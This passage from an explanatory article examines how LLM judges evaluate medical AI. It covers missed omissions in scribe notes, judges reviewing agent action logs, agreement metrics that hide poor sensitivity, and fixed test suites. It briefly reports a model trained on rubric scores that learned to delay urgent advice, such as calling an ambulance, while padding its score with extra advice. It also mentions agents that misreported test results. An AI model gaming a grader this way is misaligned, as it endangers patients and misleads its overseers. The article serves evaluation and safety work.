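People may not have this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, although they missed most of both.

The researchers tried telling the judge to check for completeness, changing how it gave its answer, asking it eight times, rewording its instructions, and having software rewrite them, but none of these obvious remedies helped much. Telling a yes-or-no judge to check for completeness mostly made it flag more notes, whether or not they were complete. The share of omissions it caught rose from 9.6% to 40.3%, but the share of complete notes it flagged also rose, from 8.9% to 31.8%.

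What did help was to have the model list the facts in the transcript first, and then check the note for each one. In the penicillin example, the list would include a childhood rash after penicillin, and the judge would then have something specific to look for. Fox and colleagues tried this in two ways:

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
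| Best of the eight ordinary judges | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps to list the facts, grade their importance and check each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that does the listing and checking, with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The version with separate steps cost 45 cents a note, about ten times as much as the single prompt, but it identified the missing fact and graded its importance, while the single prompt returned only a score.

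Giving an ordinary judge the list but still asking for one overall score improved it only about a third as much as asking for a verdict on each fact. Averaging those verdicts also lost information, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission, while a threshold on the average caught 7.6%.

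Even the best method missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with an omission. It did worst when the main statement of a fact was missing but the note still mentioned the fact elsewhere, catching 4 of 57 such cases. A doctor might still find the fact, but software that reads the allergy list will miss a penicillin reaction mentioned only in the history.

The thresholds also failed on real scribe notes. On 261 notes from the census, the single prompt flagged 85.1% of those with a verified omission, but also 44.2% of those in which the census found nothing wrong. Some of the notes in the second group may have contained real omissions, because the census used a strict standard. A new threshold lowered the two rates to 32.2% and 5.2%. A hospital that buys such a judge therefore needs to set the threshold using its own notes.

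Suki's omission judge, which also checks one fact at a time, had a recall of 0.79 and a precision of 0.56 against the clinicians' first labels. These figures measure single facts rather than whole notes, so the much better scores don't necessarily mean a better judge. The clinicians also worked from the same machine-made list of facts as the judge, so the judge could not be marked down for missing an omission that wasn't on the list.

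### What the judge can see

AI agents take actions as well as write text, so their judges also need a record of what they did. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took correct runs of agents working in a simulated patient record system and made 416 copies with one error each. Six open-weight models then judged the runs. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged, yet they flagged 56% of the correct runs. With the full log, they flagged faulty runs 75 percentage points more often than correct ones. Adding the agent's reasoning to the record of its actions made the judges worse at spotting test results that the agent had misreported.

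A simple rule can do better than a judge when the requirement is definite. In 38 copies, Ghafouri deleted a blood test that the agent had to look up before placing an order. The benchmark's grader passed all 38, while a rule that checked for the test caught every one. But the rules caught none of the 60 orders with a wrong code, and a majority vote of the judges caught them all. Together, the rules and judges caught 97% of the errors. They would probably catch fewer in practice, because the same person designed the errors and the rules.

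### What agreement with clinicians can hide

A judge can reach the same verdict as clinicians for a different reason, though developers often defend a judge by showing that it agrees with them. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, had three models judge whether chatbots' answers to medical questions were complete. The judges did poorly, with between a 49% and 66% chance of scoring a complete answer above an incomplete one.

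When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they gave the same reason in only 24.6% of cases. Their reasons partly overlapped in 45.2% and had nothing in common in 30.2%. In one case about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician objected that the answer did not warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge objected that it did not say when to stop exercising or which conditions make exercise unsafe. A developer who followed the judge's advice would not have addressed the clinician's concern.

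The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, also compared the reasons. The study also has no figure for how often two clinicians would give the same reason. That rate might not be very high, since human peer reviewers' criticisms overlap so little. Still, the result is a good reason to make a judge name the missing fact, because a verdict alone would have hidden the difference.

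Agreement is even less informative when failures are rare. The example from Abou Mrad and colleagues in which a judge and clinicians flag completely different notes has a counterpart where unsafe notes are common. The judge makes ten mistakes on 100 notes in both:

| | Unsafe notes are common | Unsafe notes are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe notes, according to clinicians | 50 | 5 |
| Unsafe notes that the judge flags | 45 | 0 |
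| Safe notes that the judge flags | 5 | 5 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 0% |

When unsafe notes are rare, a judge can reach 90% agreement and still miss every one. If 5 of 100 notes are unsafe, a judge that passes every note has 95% agreement. A judge that flags all five unsafe notes and five safe ones also has 95% agreement, but only this second judge is useful.

Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of a decision-support system for pediatricians. In that evaluation, judges that agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale passed 89% to 100% of the unsafe answers when they had to choose between pass and fail.

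When failures are rare, most warnings are false. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs contained an error, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct.

Measuring sensitivity directly takes a lot of reading. To estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within ten percentage points, a team needs about 61 failing notes. If 1% of notes fail, clinicians would have to read about 6,100 random notes to find them. They can read far fewer by checking the flagged notes and a random sample of the rest. Suppose a judge flags 500 of 10,000 notes, and 50 of the flagged notes are real failures. Clinicians read 300 of the 9,500 unflagged notes and find three failures, or 1%. That implies about 95 missed failures, so the judge's sensitivity is about 50/145, or 34%. The estimate is rough because it depends on three notes, but it is enough to show that the judge misses many failures.

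The team also has to finalize the judge's instructions before measuring any of this, because changing only the instruction had a large effect in the scribe census.

### Turning categories into a fixed test

A team can also turn its categories into test cases and run them on each new version of a model. *MedFailBench* (Ozkan, 2026) is a small example, with 44 synthetic cases written by a hospital doctor in Istanbul. Each case has a prompt, an AI system's answer, a description of what is wrong with the answer, and a severity from 1 to 5. Most also have one of six labels, such as "missed urgent escalation" or "unsafe remote dosing".

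A single clinician reviewed every case, so there is no measure of agreement between reviewers. Four cases still have no label. Sixteen cases concern missed escalation, which leaves about five for each of the other labels, so one changed answer could move a model's score on one of those labels by 20 percentage points. The set shows what dangerous answers look like, but it is too small to rank models, and Ozkan does not use it for that.

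Any fixed test loses some of what was in the original review. The number of test cases for each failure no longer reflects how often it occurs. Objections filed under "other" usually get no test, because nobody has defined them. Reviewers refine their criteria as they read more outputs, but a test keeps its original definitions. As with the rubrics that missed planted errors, a test can only find what its writer thought to include.

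These gaps do more damage when a team uses the test to choose between versions. Suppose a judge catches 90% of fabrications but 25% of omissions, and a team compares two versions of a scribe on 100 notes each:

| | Fabrications | Omissions | Actual errors | Errors the judge finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 10 | 20 | 30 | 14 |
| New version | 4 | 32 | 36 | about 12 |

The team would choose the new version even though it makes more errors. If the team did this with each update, the scribe's test scores could keep rising while it left out more and more. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of medical consultations in which a model trained on rubric scores learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling an ambulance, and to make up the lost points with extra advice.

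They recommend that clinicians compare outputs from the new and old versions on cases that were not used in development, without knowing which version wrote which output. Each comparison needs new cases, because a team that revises its system in response to the results has started to fit the system to those cases.

Fixed cases work well for detecting the return of a known failure, but finding new kinds of failure still takes open-ended review. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that if no doctor complains about pronouns, their checklist may not include a question about them. Reviewers should regularly read a random sample of recent notes, including ones the judge passed, and write down their objections before they see the checklist or the judge's verdicts. At 100 notes a month, they would need about three months to have a 95% chance of reading a note with a failure that affects 1% of notes,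 and they may still overlook it, so finding nothing new for a few months is not a good reason to stop.
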